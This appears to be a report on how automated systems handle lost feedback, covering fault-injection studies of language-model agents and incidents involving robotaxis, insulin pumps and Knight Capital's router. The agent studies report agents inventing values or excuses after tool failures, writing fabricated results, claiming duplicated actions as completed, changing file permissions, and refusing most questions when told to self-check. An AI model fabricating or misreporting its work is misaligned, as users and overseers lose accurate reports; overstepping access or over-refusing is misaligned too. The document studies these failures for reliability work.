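In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining is harmless by definition and doesn't affect the next input. Neither is true of a drifting plant, whose deviation grows while the controller waits. If abstaining loses 5 per round and L is 1, committing is the better choice at any distance up to 5 from a familiar case, because it loses at most 5 there. The more the agent loses by doing nothing, the further from familiar cases it should be willing to act. If the agent doesn't know how much it loses by doing nothing, abstaining is also an untested action.

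## Experiments on language-model agents whose tools fail

Unlike the algorithms in the last section, an agent built on a language model often has no explicit rule for handling feedback and acts on the text it is given. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a database query or a payment. Software called the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next step. Each tool result is both a measurement and an acknowledgement, and the agent can usually check a doubtful result only by making another tool call.

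In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately disrupt an agent's feedback by replacing a chosen tool result with an error message, an incomplete table or a false number. They then compare the agent's answer with the correct one. This shows how the agent reacts to a given fault, but not how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. Many of these experiments use small or inexpensive models, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest models.

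An agent that loses feedback has to notice the loss, stop relying on the bad result, find another way to finish the task if there is one, and report honestly what happened. Noticing comes first, because a rule such as "stop when a tool fails" has no effect when the agent mistakes a false result for a true one.

### Failures with and without an error message

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it, such as a privacy policy. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned the status "ok" with "REDACTED" in place of the value. The rate across all eight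 types of failure was 14.1%.

Instructing the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval had worked or failed reduced the share of dishonest answers to 0.9%. Instructions that only told the model to check the result left 4.5% to 6.5% of answers dishonest, so Sethi and colleagues credit the improvement to naming a failed state that the model could choose instead of answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined came with an instruction for failed tools. Their benchmark contains only unusable results, so it doesn't measure how often the added line makes a model reject a good one.

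### Accepting incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested complete agents on real files, databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 multi-step tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it, and introduced nine types of fault. Some faults, such as timeouts, cleared on half of all retries, and others never cleared. Four models produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model graded each final answer as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or an honest failure.

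| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. About half of Haiku's unsuccessful runs ended in a false answer, compared with a third of the smallest Llama model's. A more capable agent can therefore fail less often but have failures that are harder to catch.

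The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where partial-data faults occurred. To check that the data caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

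They call the mechanism silent ingestion because the agent accepts bad data when it first receives them and builds on them. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. Agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, and in 20.7% of runs where they retried such a call once or never. This difference does not show that retrying makes agents fabricate less, because partial data never count as a visible failure, so all those runs fall into the group with few retries. When access was denied, fabrication was about equally common however often the agent retried.

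An agent that honestly reports failure could sometimes have done better. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. These successes count as recovery in the benchmark, but on a real computer somebody may have locked the file for a reason.

### Noticing and recovering

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The study ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks with six models, a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Three faults came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth silently corrupted a result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. A judging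 model that was not told about the fault read the agent's first message after it and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials in which the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of trials in which it silently returned corrupted results. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the silent-corruption trials regardless of the values returned, they detected the corruption in only about 44% of the rest.

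The false alarms would matter a great deal if the agent had to stop at each one. At these rates, if one tool result in a hundred were silently wrong, the agent would raise about 45 false alarms for every fault it caught. If false alarms occurred independently, it would complete a fault-free task of ten calls without a false alarm only about 4% of the time. Taking a second reading when it suspects a fault would waste much less work than stopping.

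Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the test environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Runs with silent corruption matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and runs with a timeout 59.6%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Agents that noticed the fault recovered in 55.6% of trials and those that missed it in 55.7%, but this comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often, though the link weakened once the analysis also accounted for differences between models.

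The recovery rate after silent corruption can include runs in which the agent gave the user false information. For example, an agent that reads a false fuel level and reports it to the user has changed nothing in the environment, so the run can still count as recovered.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, however, removing an agent's written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. These findings are compatible because one study compared differently trained models and the other changed how the same models worked. More reasoning may help an agent question a result, but that may not make a reasoning model the safer choice.

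Telling the agent to check every result did not help in Kraishan's tests, where detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A similar measure, warning the agent about failures, worked much better on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often two models succeeded with the standard prompt and with the warning.

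| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Error message, temporary | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Silent, temporary | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

One possible explanation is that ToolMaze includes absurd results, such as a negative number of items in stock, which an alert reader can catch. A number that is 30% too high may look normal. Even with the warning, both models failed most tasks that contained a silent fault.

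### Checks and warnings

Other software can check for bad results that agents overlook. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. The model watched for problems such as endless retries. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main values appeared in the tool outputs or could be calculated from them. If not, the agent could revise the answer once. The share of correct runs rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

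With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives only half the rows, their sum matches the data it received, so the check does not detect a problem. The check also rejected correct answers. In an early version, a language model judged whether answers were fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. Even in the final version, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct runs fell by 5.7 percentage points, while its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points.

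*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests a program that checks each tool result as it arrives. The program learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the harness leaves it in place but attaches a warning and a list of other tools that could do the same job. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 28.1% of runs with these warnings and 10.9% without them. In a follow-up test, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, so the agents apparently needed the list more than the warning itself.

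The learned rules raised a false alarm on 1.39% of normal results, which gives about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls. These false alarms still affected some outcomes. Among 114 pairs of fault-free runs, only the run with warnings succeeded in five pairs, and only the run without them succeeded in another five. The rules also missed many unfamiliar faults. They caught about 80% of the ToolMaze faults but only 46% of faults modelled on real incidents, and 6 of 27 faults in which corrupted text still looked plausible. The warnings did not improve completion on the incident-based faults, although agents completed about two-thirds of those tasks anyway.

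### Withholding a bad result

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests a harness that makes the decision itself, whereas a warning leaves it to the model. In the main benchmark, agents count the catalogue records that meet two or three conditions. The faults make the catalogue return a wrong count without an error message, for instance by ignoring one of the conditions.

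The harness tests each count with extra queries, because a single response could not reveal that the catalogue had ignored a condition. If 120 samples come from liver tissue, for example, the counts for "liver and frozen" and "liver and not frozen" should add up to 120. If the catalogue ignores the second condition, it returns 120 both times, and the sum is 240.

The next table shows the share of wrong answers under silent faults, for the average of seven open models and for three versions of GPT-5.6.

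| Response to a failed check | Open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Most of the open models responded to the warning. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave a number. An agent can therefore notice a problem without stopping. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" helped only some models and had no effect unless the harness also supplied evidence of a fault.

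Withholding the count prevents wrong answers mainly by making the agent abstain. Under silent faults, the open models' share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks contain a fault, agents with this harness answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents answer 90% and get 24.6% of them wrong. Per thousand tasks, the harness prevents about 200 wrong answers and loses about 35 correct ones.

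It loses so few because it raises almost no false alarms. On fault-free tasks, the open models were correct 84.9% of the time both with and without it. When Dip and colleagues instead told the GPT-5.6 models to run the same check themselves, only 4.5% of answers under faults were wrong. But accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had started to refuse most questions.

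The method depends on a check that fits the fault. On six fault types that the team invented after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some false counts still add up correctly. The team also found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research services, including one count that was 691 times too high. They then changed one filter name in the documentation for nine services. Agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without the harness and 21.3% with it. Most of that improvement came from a simpler check, which rejected any request with a parameter that the service does not list.

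### Search tools that return a refusal

A search engine usually returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when it returns a refusal instead. They removed the passages containing the answers to 557 questions from a collection of 21 million passages, then gave seven agents either the irrelevant passages the search still returned or a short message that it had found nothing reliable.

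For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the message raised the share of "unknown" answers from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. A standing instruction not to guess raised abstention only to 32.3%, and showing the irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning raised it only to 29.2%. Search-R1, a model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, abstained less than 1% of the time and often described findings it had never received.

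Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory after a refusal, and abstained only 3.2% of the time. Across the two models, 39% of the answers after a refusal were correct. The standing instruction made them more cautious. On one set of questions, it raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate from 0.4% to 21.4%, but correct answers from memory fell by 19 percentage points and wrong ones by only 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user values a correct answer without a source.

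The researchers could time these refusals perfectly because they knew which questions had no answer in the collection, whereas a real search tool would have to guess. The best detector they tried, a language model that judged each passage, refused at least once on 61% to 71% of unanswerable questions, but also on roughly 30% of answerable ones. Using this detector reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of answerable questions from 32% to 24%.

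### How the error reaches the model

An agent can take the wrong action even after a clear error message. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the advice about an error the same but varied where it appeared in the conversation. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on temporary errors (where the model should retry), correctable errors (where it should change the request) and permanent errors (where it should stop and tell the user).

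The placement of the error information strongly affected the Llama models. With the original error message, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors. When the software deleted the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's earlier message, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note included a warning that retrying would not help. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time. The two placements made little difference on average for the other models, so the effect may be specific to Llama.

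The team then built the second version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with error messages, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software has to identify the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors in ToolMaze.

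Another test used a coding agent that had to fetch data, write a results file and test it. When the data service denied access, the agent with the added notes reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Without the notes, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%, while a second model did each in 50%. Each percentage comes from only six tasks, but the example shows that an agent can receive a plain error message, keep working and conceal that the data is missing.

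### When repeating an action does harm

Most of these tasks are requests for information, so an agent that stops leaves a question unanswered but does no other damage. Stopping can do more damage when the task is to make a payment, send an email or release software. An agent cannot send a weaker version of a payment, so if the confirmation is missing, it has to repeat the payment, wait, ask or stop.

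*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that received an error for a $200 payment that had in fact gone through. The agent sent the payment again, and the benchmark's scoring did not catch the duplicate. The paper recommends checking the account before deciding whether to retry. Stopping would have been right in this case, but if the first payment had failed, stopping would have left it unpaid. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores whether a retry was justified by what the agent could see, separately from whether it worked.

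In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking duplicated an action in 20% to 72% of runs on one task, depending on how severe the faults were. Checking before each retry made duplicates much rarer. But a check can miss a request that is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes involving charges, emails, deployments and similar actions. The strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes where it had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of episodes where the request was still on its way when they checked.

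Li proves that this is unavoidable without further help. An agent cannot tell a delayed request from a lost one until it arrives. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request will therefore also resend after a long enough delay and cause a duplicate, unless it can wait out a known maximum delay.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It makes repeating a payment as safe as repeating "set the target to 21 °C". When every service accepted such keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and the agents did not have to act less. Without keys, an agent that cannot rule out a delayed request has to risk a duplicate, leave the action undone or ask somebody who can find out. Users may not learn that anything went wrong, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of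 the episodes with a duplicated action.

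## Records of deployed systems that lost feedback

Unlike agents in fault-injection experiments, deployed systems encounter unplanned faults, and their mistakes affect people who are not part of any test. Robotaxis have blocked streets because they stopped to wait for help. A trading program lost its owner $460 million because it kept trading. Automated insulin pumps keep working but switch to a fixed dose when the sensor drops out.

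### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. The sensors on Waymo's driverless taxis still worked, and the taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. In some cases, however, a taxi sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and it waits for a reply.

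Waymo (2026) set out the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signal outages; cars cross dark junctions without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
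| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

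Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is nearly twice as many as were in the area. The figures in the filing work out to about two stops per car. The total number of stops is also a rough measure, because it includes waits in ordinary traffic jams and counts a two-minute stop the same as a one-hour stop. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

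Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the rate would have been about one stop for every four or five crossings, so the true rate was lower. Neither document gives the number of crossings that needed a human answer, or how often an operator told a car not to go. The second figure matters most for judging the rule, because if operators approved almost every request, little would have been lost by letting the cars go without asking.

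Long delays can build up even when requests arrive only modestly faster than operators can answer them. Suppose the operators can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The queue grows by five a minute, so after 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 14 minutes to reach an operator. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty when cars need help at different times. The mentor models in reinforcement learning assume that every question gets an answer before the agent acts, and here that assumption failed for many cars at once.

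According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called that line 31 times in total. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that first responders had to move and declines to speculate about the responders' experience.

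### Whether stopping was a safe default

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether pausing in an active lane counts as a safe fallback. When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and Smith has pushed for four years to have the industry's standard set a minimum for what qualifies. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help, Smith would class it as level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning it does not depend on a person to stay safe. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the right class.

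Before Waymo published its account, Smith also suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone. Pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival may then clear a car that still cannot move because the car blocking it is further down the queue. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operation, including a backup for catastrophic failures.

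Waymo's main technical change makes its cars act more readily. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars an explanation for a dark signal and reduces the number of requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert. Waymo describes the confirmation rule as a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suits the size of its fleet. This is plausible, since a single power cut can darken a hundred signals, and the cars were sending separate requests for each junction. But a car that sends fewer requests also loses the operator's check when it has misjudged a junction, and Waymo has not published how often that happens.

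The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, has mostly dealt with matters other than the stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo kept its stoppage figures confidential at a public conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo released them voluntarily three weeks later. It told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. In August, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area. Commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposes new rules on exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but the list of issues does not include the stoppages.

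New California rules require companies to answer first responders' hotline calls within 30 seconds and let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must direct their fleets to leave such an area within two minutes. A car that cannot move until an operator answers would be unable to follow that instruction.

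### A fleet that stopped together in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped and that several drivers could not avoid them and hit them from behind. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and could not get effective help through the car's emergency button or phone. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

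According to the commentary, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule to stop on the spot. That fits one passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car stopped just after a turn, and the screen displayed a notice that staff would respond within five minutes. After ten minutes, a customer-service agent blamed a network fault. However, the police's preliminary finding was only a "system fault", and Baidu had not published the cause by early September.

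If the commentary is right, Baidu's cars in Wuhan could get no remote help, whereas Waymo's operators in San Francisco could still reach their cars but were too slow. A draft national standard completed in June would require the driving system to respond reasonably using its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and would not let it leave the problem to a remote helper. A car could still stop, but it would have to do so in a reasonable way on its own.

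The loss of service lasted much longer than the fault. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began authorising robotaxis again in July, after a suspension of several months. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars returned in August, starting in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

### Later stops and the opposite mistake

Waymo's cars caused more jams in San Francisco in 2026, though lost feedback was not the obvious cause. On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of them. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An electric car that waits long enough can thus become unable to leave when the road clears.

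*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several robotaxis caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service. This time Waymo had followed the storm forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet in advance is also a way of acting less, but it takes effect while the cars can still drive to the depot. During the blackout, Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the backlog.

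The day before the flood pause, news came that the California Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, which is the opposite failure to stopping and blocking streets. These incidents may be unrelated to the changes after the blackout, but they show why a company cannot solve the problem of blocked streets just by making its cars more willing to proceed.

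### Insulin pumps without a glucose reading

Stopping is not a safe default for an insulin pump used by a person with type 1 diabetes. The person's body makes too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so without an outside supply, blood sugar climbs to dangerous levels. An automated pump adjusts its dose using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body. The Omnipod 5, for example, recalculates the dose every five minutes to bring blood sugar towards a target that the user sets between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre.

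The readings can stop because the pump and the sensor have no clear line between them on the body, another device interferes, or a new sensor is still warming up. After 20 minutes without a reading, which is four missed calculations, the pump's app displays "Limited". Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, a summary of the software's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes this mode as basal-only, meaning that the pump delivers only the slow background insulin a person needs even without eating. Abbott, which makes one of the compatible sensors, says that after a warm-up the pump returns to automatic dosing once readings are available.

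Returning to the basal dose is the zero rule, not the hold rule, because the basal dose is roughly what keeps an undisturbed patient near the target. Suppose someone needs one unit of background insulin an hour, and the sensor drops out for two hours while the pump is delivering three units an hour to counter a meal. Holding the last rate would deliver six units instead of two. If the sensor had dropped out while the pump was pausing delivery, holding would deliver none. The basal dose still carries some risk, since a patient whose blood sugar was already falling keeps receiving insulin that the automatic mode might have withheld.

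The 20-minute limit is a compromise too. If it were shorter, every brief loss of signal would change the display and users might learn to ignore it, but if it were longer, it would take them longer to find out that the pump was no longer adjusting the dose to their blood sugar.

The fallback responds to missing readings, but a false reading does not trigger it because the pump is still receiving data. If the sensor reads too high, the pump can deliver far too much insulin, which can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness or death. If it reads too low, the pump can suspend delivery for so long that the patient develops ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Detecting a false reading depends partly on the patient. Patients should check with a separate blood glucose meter when the readings do not match their symptoms, and switch to manual mode if the sensor seems wrong, but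 they cannot do either while asleep.

### A trading program that lost count

Knight Capital was a US broker whose order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The router needed feedback on how many shares these had bought or sold so that it could stop once the customer's order was filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the router lost this feedback on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

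The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's program. This left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was full, and Knight did not retest it. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag for a different purpose. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

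When trading began, customers' orders that carried the switch started the old function on the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were filled but did not send this information to the router, so the router kept trading as if they were unfilled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

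Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up, but the screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

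The staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started the old function on those servers as well. Software teams commonly revert to an earlier version as a safe default, but this is safe only if the earlier version worked. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

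A simple check could have replaced the lost count. The SEC faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison needs no information from the exchanges, because the router records every order it sends. For a customer order of 1,000 shares, the router could stop after sending orders for 1,000 shares if it had received no reports on what happened to them. If some of those orders failed, the customer would get too few shares, which is a much smaller problem.

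An automatic limit on Knight's total position would also have worked. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the software didn't enforce it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds.

Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, and it still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. In the settlement, the firm agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and connected its capital limits to its trading systems.

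### What made stopping harmful or harmless

| | Robotaxis | Insulin pump | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A human answer or the link to the cloud | The patient's blood sugar | The number of shares already traded |
| What the system did | Stopped in place | Switches to a background dose | Kept sending orders |
| What happens without action | The car stays put, but traffic builds up | Blood sugar rises | The position stops growing, but its value still changes |
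| Can it undo a wrong action? | The car can drive on, but the delay remains | It cannot remove insulin it has delivered | Only by trading back, usually at a loss |
| Safe default | Parking out of traffic, if the car can get there | The background dose, for a limited time | Sending no more orders |
| Units affected together | Dozens to hundreds | Usually one | One server, then all eight |

The trading case is the easiest to judge because stopping had almost no downside. The customers already had their shares, and every further order made things worse. Knight's position was a running total of the router's trades, so it changed only when the router traded. The trades also got harder to undo as they accumulated. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so the firm's own orders were moving prices against it.

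A stopped robotaxi stays where it is, but the street around it keeps changing, and the harm depends on how many other cars have stopped. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight would need help at once, and more than 20 would need it at once less than 0.02% of the time. A team that could help 20 cars at a time would therefore appear to have plenty of capacity. But a blackout or a lost cloud link could cause many cars to need help together. Years of ordinary operation would give little warning of such a surge, and a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the risk.

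The robotaxis also show that a safe default can disappear while a system waits. A car can easily park at the side of the road while traffic is moving, but later it may be stuck in a junction behind another robotaxi. The insulin pump's default is always available because it needs only the pump and a dose setting that does not depend on the sensor.

### Successes that leave no record

Incident records contain the failures that somebody noticed and found worth investigating. When a pump switches to its background dose for half an hour at night and then recovers, nobody has a reason to write a report. Similarly, a footnote in the SEC's order says that Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, which stopped those strategies from trading when their losses or profits went beyond set limits. Each time such a shutdown works, it prevents the event that would have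 led to an investigation.

Incident records make it hard to judge a cautious rule because they include the harm it causes but not the harm it prevents. Suppose that waiting for an operator's answer prevents one collision in every 2,000 crossings of a dark signal. On the day of the blackout, it would have prevented three or four. No record would list those collisions, although several mention the blocked ambulance. Incautious driving can also be easier to miss, because a car that wrongly drives through a dark junction and hits nothing attracts less attention than one that blocks the road.

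Waymo claims 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, KQED reports, but that figure covers all its driving and cannot isolate the effect of the confirmation rule. The count of 7,000 crossings is more useful because it shows how often the system met the same difficulty and got through, which companies rarely publish. Evaluating the rule would also require the number of confirmation requests, the waiting times and the share of requests that operators refused. Waymo reports its stoppages to the state every quarter but claims confidentiality for those data.
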